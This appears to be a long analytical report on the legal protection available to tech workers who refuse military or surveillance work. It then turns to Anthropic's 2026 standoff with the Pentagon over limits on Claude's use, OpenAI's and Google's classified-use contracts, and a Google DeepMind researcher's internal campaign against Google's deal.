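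The lawyers rejected two arguments for the other side. The first was that the invitation linked to a toolkit, which linked to the campaign's petition, which included a demand about employees' safety. They found this connection too indirect. The second was that the Israeli contracts could damage Microsoft's reputation, then its profits and eventually employees' pay. Almost any business decision affects profits, so accepting this argument would bring nearly every disagreement with management under the Act. Earlier decisions had excluded attempts to influence a company's product or its general direction.

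Under the precedents, the choice of products and customers belongs to management, with no clear exception for the people who do the work. Engineers can reasonably argue that what they are told to build is a large part of their job, so objecting to building a surveillance system could count as objecting to their working conditions.

The rule is less settled when a protest mixes workplace and political aims. In *Home Depot* (2024), the board ruled that the law protected an employee who wore "BLM," for Black Lives Matter, on a work apron, because the message grew out of staff complaints about racism at the store. It held that improving working conditions need only be one of a protest's aims, even if it isn't the main one. A federal appeals court declined to enforce the decision in 2025 on other grounds, and the NLRB's general counsel, Crystal Carey, wants the board to overturn it. Labor Relations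 Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026), a commentary by employment lawyers, concludes that a workplace demand must be a genuine aim of the protest, not an afterthought.

The Microsoft opinion is advice to a regional office and does not bind the board. But the general counsel decides which cases to prosecute, and courts generally cannot review a decision to drop one, so the two organisers probably cannot take their case further under this Act.

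Google's protesters have a better argument about their aims, because they also complained about harassment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim colleagues. They could still lose protection because of how they protested. In *NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939), the Supreme Court allowed a company to dismiss workers who had occupied its factory. The employees who left Kurian's floor when security asked them to are in a stronger position than those who stayed until the police came.

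The harassment complaints also gave the workers a possible second claim, under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids employers to retaliate against workers who oppose discrimination in employment. In September 2025 Beth Freeman, a federal judge in California, let the dismissed Google workers pursue this claim. Google had argued that their conduct was too disruptive to be protected, but Freeman said that depended on evidence the court had not yet heard. In July 2026 a judge in New York allowed part of a similar suit by Skaf, another former employee, to proceed, according to Reason's *Retaliation Lawsuit Against Google by Ex-Employee Who Engaged in Anti-Israel Protests* (2026). Skaf had asked in 2021 whether Nimbus complied with Google's AI Principles, but that question alone would not support a Title VII claim, because the principles do not concern discrimination at work.

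Winning a case can also take years and bring little. In late 2019 Google dismissed several activists, some of whom had protested against its work with the US border agency. A year later the NLRB filed a complaint about two of the dismissals (CBS News, *Google illegally fired two employees pushing for workplace rights, regulators say*). Google settled with four engineers in 2022 on undisclosed terms. One of them, Kathryn Spiers, said, "There is no real recourse" (quoted in Masmoudi 2022, *Today's News & Commentary*). The NLRB can order an employer to reinstate workers and give them back pay, but it cannot fine the employer. One of the 44 organisers whom Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025) interviewed for *The Future of Tech Labor* said that what an employer had to pay was "nothing compared to the amount of money that they make every year."

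### Refusing one task

A worker who keeps a refusal pledge may also lack legal protection, because refusing one part of the job while drawing full pay is usually a partial strike, which the National Labor Relations Act does not protect. Employees who stop work entirely over pay or conditions give up their wages, and their employer may permanently replace them but may not dismiss them for striking. Judges have reasoned that workers may stop work but may not stay on and set their own terms. In *NLRB v. Montgomery Ward* (1946), a federal appeals court applied this rule to employees who did their ordinary work but refused to process orders from another plant whose workers were on strike.

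Suppose ten engineers refuse to work on a surveillance contract but continue their other projects. Their refusal is unprotected both because they object to a customer and because they refuse only part of their work. If they refused because the contract required unpaid overtime, their aim would qualify for protection, and the NLRB would probably protect a single refusal but not a series of them. If they stopped all work to protest the overtime, the Act would protect them.

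On this reading, Google could probably have dismissed the nine engineers who declined to build the air gap in 2018.

Religious objectors have more protection. Title VII requires an employer to accommodate a worker's religious beliefs unless doing so would substantially burden the business, a standard the Supreme Court strengthened in *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023). Federal guidelines extend this protection to moral beliefs that a person holds as strongly as others hold religious ones. A lifelong pacifist could therefore ask for a transfer away from weapons work, but an engineer who objects to one government's policies would probably not qualify. In a related case, *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), a Jehovah's Witness resigned after his employer moved him to a department that made tank turrets. The Supreme Court held that Indiana could not deny him unemployment benefits, but it did not give him his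 job back.

### Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical

Many US states also let employees sue if an employer dismisses them for a reason that violates public policy. The New Jersey Supreme Court recognised this right in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980) but ruled against the plaintiff, a doctor who had refused to continue with a drug project.

Grace Pierce was the only physician on a team at Ortho developing a liquid form of loperamide, a diarrhoea medicine, for infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained 44 times the concentration of saccharin that regulators allowed in diet soft drinks, at a time when scientists suspected that saccharin caused cancer. The team first agreed to look for another formula, then gave way to management. Pierce refused to continue, citing the Hippocratic oath. Ortho took her off the project and offered her other work. She regarded this as a demotion,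 resigned and sued, arguing that Ortho had in effect dismissed her.

The court held that an at-will employee can sue over a dismissal that violates "a clear mandate of public policy." Judges could find such a mandate in legislation, regulations, earlier rulings and sometimes a professional code of ethics. Pierce could point to no rule that forbade the research, and the court found the oath too general. Ortho still needed the Food and Drug Administration's permission to test the drug on people, so nobody was in immediate danger. The judges distinguished a profession's recognised ethics from an employee's personal morals, and warned that "chaos would result" if one doctor could decide, as a matter of conscience, whether research continued.

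That last argument seems weak on these facts. Pierce refused to take part, and Ortho could have carried on with another doctor. But the distinction between professional rules and personal morals is a serious obstacle for software engineers, who are seldom licensed and whose codes of ethics rarely have legal force. An engineer who refused to work on Nimbus would have to identify a specific public rule that the work broke.

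New Jersey's Conscientious Employee Protection Act of 1986 went somewhat further. It protects workers who refuse to take part in something they reasonably believe is illegal, or incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy on health, safety or the environment, but it does not protect refusals based only on personal conscience.

### Conscience in German labour law

Germany's Federal Labour Court considered a similar refusal in 1989. Doctors at a pharmaceutical company were researching an anti-nausea drug that could help cancer patients. They learned from an internal document that the company also saw it as a possible treatment for soldiers with radiation sickness in a nuclear war. They refused to continue because they believed such a drug could make nuclear war seem easier to fight, and the company dismissed them.

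German law requires an employer's instructions to be fair to both sides, and the court held that fairness includes respecting the worker's constitutional freedom of conscience. A judge first asks whether the objection is a serious moral decision that the worker feels bound to follow. The worker does not have to show that a law or professional code forbids the task, or that most people would share the objection.

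The judge then weighs that decision against the employer's interests, considering whether the worker could have foreseen the conflict when taking the job, whether the employer urgently needs this particular person, whether more conflicts are likely and whether other work is available. The Federal Labour Court sent the doctors' case back to a lower court to examine these points. An employer with no other suitable work may still be able to dismiss the objector. The same court confirmed this approach in 2011, in a case about a Muslim shop worker who had refused to handle alcohol.

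A refusal pledge could help an engineer in such a case by showing that the objection was sincere and long-standing. But it could hurt an engineer who signed it and then joined a weapons manufacturer, because the conflict would have been easy to foresee.

German law protects workers who refuse a task much more than American law does. But it also puts less pressure on the project, because the employer can satisfy the court by reassigning the objector and giving the task to someone else. Ortho had offered Pierce much the same arrangement.

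### What whistleblower law adds

Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report wrongdoing, but some also protect those who refuse to commit it. California's labour code, for example, forbids employers to punish workers for refusing to take part in illegal activity. This protection does not help most signers of refusal pledges, because the military and surveillance contracts they oppose are usually legal.

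SB 53, the California law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, also protects some employees who report dangers that are not otherwise illegal. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the Act. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The developer may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

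The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who comes across a dangerous test result may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. It also does not cover disclosures to journalists or the public, which the "right to warn" letter had asked companies to permit.

In May 2025 U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which does not appear to have become law. It would protect contractors as well as employees when they report AI security flaws, violations of federal law or serious dangers to the public. Workers who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay.

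Suppose a safety researcher in California believes that a new model could help someone cause a catastrophe and that the company is ignoring the evidence. SB 53 protects the researcher if they send that evidence to the Attorney General. But if the researcher also refuses to keep training the model and the company dismisses them, it can say the refusal was the reason. A court would have to decide whether the report contributed to the dismissal and, if so, whether the company had clearly proved that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway.

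## Anthropic's limits on military use in 2026

In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic refused to remove two limits on how the US military could use its Claude models. The Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and declared the company a risk to national security. Anthropic kept both limits, making this the strongest recent case of a company keeping a pledge under pressure. That same week, however, it dropped an older and more ambitious pledge about when it would stop developing more powerful AI.

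### The two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, and by January 2026 the Pentagon could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

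Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He noted that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so he thought the law had fallen behind the technology. His objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, was mostly practical. He thought current AI was too unreliable for them, but he accepted that they might one day be vital to national defence and offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable.

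The limits were therefore narrow. They allowed foreign surveillance and AI that helps people choose targets. Anthropic could also drop the second limit without contradicting itself once its models improved. Google's Maven petitioners, who wanted their company out of warfare, would have objected to much of what Anthropic was willing to do.

### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into all the department's AI contracts.

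Pentagon officials told Axios that they did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or rush autonomous weapons into use. They objected to a private company deciding how the government could use AI for national security. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later told the court that Anthropic had offered exceptions to one of its limits, but only if the Pentagon called for permission in real time. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on a phone call to a supplier during an operation. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which media reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

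Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, he would designate it a "supply chain risk," a label the government had never applied to an American company. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods it needs. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. On 26 February he announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to their request," and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

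The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal letter that Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On the morning the letter arrived, Michael had emailed Amodei new contract language and commented, "I think we are very close here."

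### The court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. The older law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems when an "adversary" might sabotage them. The newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, defines the risk more broadly, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under it.

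In the California case, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had illegally punished the company for criticising them in public and had given it no chance to respond first. She left the Pentagon free to choose a different supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two to one, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts. The majority held that the 2018 law covers any supplier that might "manipulate" a product to deny its user a function, even with good intentions. Anthropic cannot alter a model the Pentagon has already installed, but it shapes each new version through training, and the majority thought the Pentagon could not be expected to stay on old versions. The majority also disagreed with Lin about motive, finding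 that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, saying she thought Congress had meant the law for deceptive sabotage, not for a contractor that openly enforces its own restrictions.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would agree to a rehearing because it had overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)).

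Neither court was asked to enforce the limits, and Anthropic could drop them at any time without breaking a law. The litigation affects how much business Anthropic risks by keeping them. Under Lin's ruling, a company that refuses a government customer's terms risks losing that customer. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, it also risks being excluded from other contractors' work for the Pentagon, which should make the next supplier more hesitant to refuse.

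Meanwhile, the Pentagon replaced Claude. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported the plan in September. By early October the department had stopped using Claude, including in the Maven system, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the switch had not hampered operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*), but he had a commercial interest in saying so because Palantir sells the Maven platform. Even so, the military found other suppliers, as it had when Google withdrew from Maven.

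### Why Anthropic held out

The Pentagon could not delete the limits without Anthropic's agreement, but the contract gave Anthropic no reason to withhold it. The contract also offered little protection against a secret breach. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the limits as "purely contractual," since Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. If an intelligence officer had used Claude to monitor Americans, the company might never have found out.

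The leadership's willingness to lose money explains more. The Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year, which was less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue of about $14 billion at the time. The designation threatened much more revenue. Anthropic told the court that, if the full measures stood, it could lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

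Amodei knew about the threatened designation when he refused, so he accepted a serious risk. He may also have judged that the company could survive it. He thought the designation was unlawful, most of Anthropic's customers had nothing to do with the Pentagon, and few rivals had models as good. If so, he was largely right, as the company's annualised revenue passed $30 billion in April and other parts of the government were soon discussing how to use its new Mythos model for cybersecurity.

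Staff expectations may have mattered too, but there is no public evidence that employees would have left if Anthropic had given way. No group is known to have signed a refusal pledge or threatened to resign over the two limits. Executives might still have worried, because several of Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI after disagreements about its direction, the company recruits people who care about AI safety, and its researchers could easily find other jobs. In a leaked internal memo of 27 February, Amodei told employees that the company had kept its red lines with integrity. He evidently thought they would care, although most chief executives would have written something similar.

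Replacement costs alone would probably not have justified the refusal. As an invented example, suppose the designation cost Anthropic $2 billion and each departing researcher cost $5 million to replace. At least 400 researchers would have had to leave before giving in became the more expensive choice. Fewer researchers might have been enough if they included the people who led the company's most important projects, or if executives thought the designation would never take full effect.

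Public attention made it harder for Anthropic to back down. By the deadline, Amodei had defended the limits in a long essay, a New York Times interview and a public statement, and a reversal would have damaged his credibility with customers and staff. Many people also approved of the refusal, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US free app chart that weekend. But publicity seems to have made the punishment worse. Lin noted that the private negotiations had stayed respectful, and that nobody in the government had called Anthropic a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press.

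Anthropic's leaders probably kept the limits because they believed in them and were in a position to defend them. The contract gave them something specific to refuse, and publicity made it harder to back down. The evidence that staff pressure influenced them is much weaker.

### The letter from Google and OpenAI staff

On 26 February employees of Google and OpenAI published a petition titled "We Will Not Be Divided." They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The signers accused the Pentagon, which was negotiating with both companies, of playing them off against each other. They argued that this would fail if people at each company knew the others' position, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*.

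The reasoning was sound, because a company that refuses alone loses the contract to a rival. If every leading developer refuses, the Pentagon has to accept the limits or use a weaker model. Elon Musk's company xAI had already agreed to "all lawful purposes" use, but officials did not regard its Grok model as a full substitute for Claude. Google and OpenAI could therefore have made Anthropic's position much stronger by refusing too.

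The number of signatures grew quickly:

| Date | Google | OpenAI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February, early evening in California | More than 160 | More than 40 | More than 200 |
| 27 February | 176 | 47 | 223 |
| 28 February | 573 | 93 | 666 |
| By 10 March | No separate figure | No separate figure | Nearly 900 |

The first row is from Axios, the second from Lee (2026) and the last from Fortune (2026). The figures for 28 February come from a blog post, Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026), but they fit the trend. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* gave an intermediate total of just over 450, when about half the signers were apparently anonymous. The organisers checked that every signer worked at one of the two companies but let signers withhold their names from the public.

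On 28 February the signers made up about 0.3 per cent of the staff of Google's parent company and at least 0.9 per cent of the staff of OpenAI, which had fewer than 10,000 employees. They were more important than those percentages suggest if many of them worked on AI models. More than 100 of Google's AI employees sent a separate letter asking Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, for the same limits, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. That letter may have had more influence inside Google because its signers worked on AI. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position.

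The open letter did not commit its signers to any action, such as refusing work on a Pentagon contract or resigning if their employers signed one. Executives at both companies could therefore ignore the request without expecting to lose employees. Some employees of the two companies later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

### OpenAI's agreement

On the evening the letter appeared, Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that he shared Anthropic's two red lines and wanted a deal to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified networks. He announced a deal the next day, 27 February, hours after the government cut off Anthropic. He wrote that the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI's principles on surveillance and weapons and that "we put them into our agreement" (The Intercept (2026)).

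OpenAI (2026) argued that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's, and said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. But the extract OpenAI published shows that the contract allowed the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes." The contract barred using the system to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. That is a much weaker promise than Anthropic's, because it added little to the restrictions the government was already under. OpenAI replied that the contract referred to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits later by changing its own rules.

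OpenAI's arrangement may allow stronger monitoring than Anthropic's did. Its models run only in the cloud, with safety systems that OpenAI operates and updates, and it planned to have staff with security clearances follow how the Pentagon used them. Anthropic had no comparable view of the Pentagon's use of Claude. If OpenAI's monitoring works as described, the company could detect some breaches itself, but outsiders cannot check whether it does, and OpenAI can only enforce the limits in its contract. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claim to have prevented domestic mass surveillance "misleading at best."

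Altman soon conceded that OpenAI had rushed the announcement. On 3 March he published a message, first sent to staff, with new contract language under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans (Townhall). The amendment also covered personal data bought from commercial sources, which was Amodei's main example. Altman added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use OpenAI's services unless the contract was changed again. The word "intentionally" leaves it unclear whether the ban covers Americans whose data an analyst collects while looking for somebody else.

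Employees probably contributed to these changes, since Altman explained them to staff before he told the public. He was also facing heavy criticism from customers and the press, so it is difficult to separate their influence from that of employees. Fortune reported that OpenAI had lost at least one employee over the agreement, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work. She objected that the company had not deliberated enough about surveillance and lethal autonomy before announcing it. OpenAI did not see a wave of resignations like the one its staff had threatened in 2023, when Microsoft had promised them all jobs.

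Google did not adopt the limits the signers had asked for, and in April it agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose.

### Pledges the companies rewrote

Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February, the day Amodei met Hegseth. The original 2023 policy was one of the most demanding pledges any AI company had made. In it, Anthropic promised to pause training or releasing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities, regardless of what its competitors did.

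Version 3.0 dropped this unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. It promises to publish a safety roadmap, though it may miss or revise the goals. It also promises regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. It still expects to delay development in some circumstances, chiefly if it is ahead of its competitors and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

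Anthropic gave several reasons. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It had also found that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Some of the strongest security measures it had envisaged were more than any single company could achieve, and governments had not introduced the rules it had hoped for.

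These are substantial arguments, and a pause by one company might well achieve little. But competition was already intense in 2023, and a promise to stop regardless of competitors is useful mainly when competitors do not stop. Anthropic's management and board could make the change without anyone else's consent. There is no good evidence that the Pentagon dispute caused the change, since Hegseth was demanding different usage terms and the company had been working on the revision for months.

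Anthropic may have kept one commitment and abandoned the other because they put different amounts of money at risk. Defending the two military limits risked a few billion dollars in a business that was growing very quickly. A long pause in training could have lost the company its place among the leading developers, and with it most of its future revenue. The military limits were also easy to apply because Hegseth demanded their removal by a fixed hour, whereas the trigger for a pause depended on uncertain tests that Anthropic interpreted itself.

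OpenAI had changed its own rules on military work two years earlier, in January 2024, when it removed "military and warfare" from the forbidden uses listed in its usage policy. It kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people, and presented the new version as clearer and easier to apply. After The Intercept noticed the deletion, a spokesperson said that some national security work fitted OpenAI's mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The old wording had left it unclear whether such work was allowed.

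OpenAI removed the whole military category from its banned uses, which allowed much more than a narrow exception for defensive cybersecurity would have. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril to improve defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. No customer had to threaten OpenAI to get the ban removed, and no resignations are known to have followed.

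## The autonomous weapons pledge and Google's 2026 Pentagon contract

In 2018 thousands of AI researchers pledged not to help make weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, also signed as an organisation, so the pledge was both a refusal pledge and a company pledge. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Several of the pledge's best-known signers held senior posts at Google at the time, and a researcher there had spent two months trying to get them to stop the deal.

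### What the signers promised

In July 2018, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, announced the autonomous weapons pledge, signed by more than 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals (Future of Life Institute, 2018). The individuals included Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind; Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research; Elon Musk; and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. The total number of signatories has since passed 5,200.

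In the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), the signers asked governments for laws against these weapons. Because such laws did not yet exist, they also promised to "neither participate in nor support" anyone's development, manufacture, trade or use of the weapons.

The Never Again pledge listed steps signers must take if their employer did what they had pledged to oppose, ending with resignation. The weapons pledge lists no such steps and does not define "support". An engineer who writes targeting software for an autonomous drone clearly breaks the pledge. It is much less clear whether an engineer breaks it by improving a general-purpose model that an army later builds into a drone, or by staying at a company that sells the army the model.

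DeepMind's signature was also weak because Google owned DeepMind, which could not veto Google's contracts. DeepMind had once had a firmer assurance, since Hassabis sold the company to Google in 2014 on the condition that nothing like the 2026 deal would happen, according to the blog post *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*. But after the sale Google controlled both parties to that agreement, and no outsider had standing to enforce it.

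### Turner's campaign

Alexander Turner was an AI safety research scientist at Google DeepMind, DeepMind's name since Google merged it with another of its AI groups in 2023. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes his attempt to stop the Pentagon deal. This is one participant's account, and it omits most of what people told him privately. He warns readers that they cannot check the little he does say about those conversations.

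He began in late January 2026, after federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, and at first he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the immigration agencies. He considered a petition, a sit-in, a strike and a mass resignation, but expected them all to fail. Google had already ignored a large petition on the subject, and he thought its executives had learned to withstand the usual tactics.

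#### One executive or 100 engineers

Turner guessed that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers left, because AI companies depend on a few stars who are very hard to replace. He first thought he might need ten of those stars. Then he remembered that Dean, by then Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models, had publicly condemned ICE. Dean had joined Google in its first years, and colleagues revered him. Turner believed that Dean's departure would be a disaster for the company and that Dean might be able to change its policy on his own. He thought a coalition of senior people would be easier to break up, because management could offer its most important members perhaps $15 million each to stay.

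Some invented figures show the plan's appeal and its weakness. If 100 engineers threaten to resign, half of them would really go, and each costs $2 million to replace, the expected loss is $100 million. If losing one executive would cost $5 billion by delaying the company's main product, even a 10 per cent chance of that means an expected loss of $500 million. But if refusing the Pentagon would cost the company $2 billion in lost business and government retaliation, management would give way only if it thought the executive was more than 40 per cent likely to leave. The plan therefore depended on Dean being willing to go and on Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, believing that he was.

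Turner reasoned that Dean's 2018 pledge not to support autonomous weapons required him to leave Google once it sold its AI without restrictions to a military that wanted such weapons. Dean may never have read the pledge that way, since its text doesn't mention leaving a job.

#### The petition and the court brief

On 9 February Turner wrote to Dean, who suggested emailing Pichai, Hassabis and the head of Google Cloud. None of the three replied. Dean agreed to have lunch with Turner a few weeks later.

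Before they met, the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum over Claude, and Turner shifted his focus to preventing a similar deal at Google. He was at a conference in Paris run by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose steering committee Russell chairs. Answering Turner's question, Russell told the audience that the association would probably poll its members on supporting Anthropic's right to refuse. He added that it seemed to be up to Google and OpenAI whether to take the same stand. By Turner's account, the poll never took place and no statement followed, although the association's interim director had encouraged people to join so that they could vote. Bengio's office declined to make a statement.

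Turner had more success inside Google. On 26 February he posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel calling for support for Anthropic, and more than 125 colleagues responded with a heart. He then wrote to them privately, because he understood that Google disapproved of organising in large internal channels. Within a day or two about 250 people had signed a petition to Dean, the letter the press reported when it had just over 100 signatures. They asked him to do everything in his power to stop any deal that allowed mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous weapons without human control.

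In early March the non-profit Protect Democracy organised a court brief in which AI professionals supported Anthropic against the Pentagon. Turner signed it and persuaded others to sign, including Dean. Eighteen people from Google DeepMind signed, eight of whom Turner says he recruited. Dean's signature is the campaign's clearest success, because he was a senior executive publicly taking a side in a dispute on which Google had said nothing.

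#### The 25-page proposal

Senior managers kept telling Turner that Google would never accept "all lawful use" terms. He didn't believe them and wrote a memo explaining why. Google had many government contracts to protect and faced antitrust cases from the same government, and it had given in before when less was at stake.

He also worried that if Dean did threaten to leave, Pichai would ask what it would take to keep him, and that a vague answer would produce a vague contract. He used his holiday to draft 25 pages of specific terms, built on two rules:

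- Google's AI would not be part of any system that selects and attacks targets unless a human had appropriate control over each attack, with exceptions for uses such as shooting down missiles.
- Google's AI would not turn bulk data into profiles of individuals who were not already under investigation, whatever their nationality.

A neutral auditor would check compliance with the first rule. A review body of seven senior employees, chosen by the chief scientist, would advise on contracts and could delay them by up to ten days. Pichai could overrule the body, but each override would appear in a yearly report to Google's AI staff. He could also dissolve it, but only after giving notice and disclosing any unresolved breaches. Turner designed these provisions so that management could not drop the limits as quietly as it had dropped the weapons clause from Google's AI Principles. Google could still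 have repealed these internal rules, but employees would have had a warning and some evidence to use.

Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that he lead the review body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner keeps the rest of the conversation private. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to members of their teams, who liked the proposal but said an answer would take months, and Google signed the contract before he got one.

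#### The letter to Pichai

On 27 April more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. According to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*, DeepMind staff largely coordinated the letter, and about two-fifths of the signers worked at DeepMind and another two-fifths in the cloud division. Quartz (2026) reported that more than 18 signers were senior staff, ranked from principal to vice president. The signers also asked Google to disclose its existing Pentagon contracts and to set up a permanent ethics board that included employees.

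Their main argument was that Google could not monitor what the Pentagon did with its AI on classified networks, because those networks have no connection to the public internet. They wrote that harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them." Turner would have preferred a narrower demand but signed anyway.

Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported the staff letter to Pichai shortly after noon Washington time. Google and the Pentagon signed the contract at 4 p.m. that day, according to a source in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A letter published a few hours earlier could hardly have changed terms the negotiators had already settled. Turner learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 that night.

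### The terms

Google amended an agreement it already had with the Pentagon. The public knows the main terms from The Information, whose report Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) summarised:

- The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose."
- The parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for," mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons, including target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control."
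- Google gets no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

The second term resembles Anthropic's two limits but is much weaker. It uses "should not," which expresses a wish, instead of "shall not," which would have created a duty. The word "appropriate" also lets the Pentagon decide how much human control is enough. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons, so a weapon could comply with the policy and still be the kind that signers of the 2018 pledge opposed.

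Lawyers who compared the deal with OpenAI's thought Google's was weaker. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to have obtained some contractual guarantee against domestic surveillance, and that "even that contractual guarantee is not present in Google's deal." He reads Google's deal as requiring the company to remove any safeguard that blocks something lawful the government wants to do. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, so other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

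Google presented the deal as ordinary. A spokesperson told Reuters that giving the Pentagon access to commercial models on industry-standard terms was "a responsible approach to supporting national security." Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company said it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of suppliers. Four days after the signing, the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements covering AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

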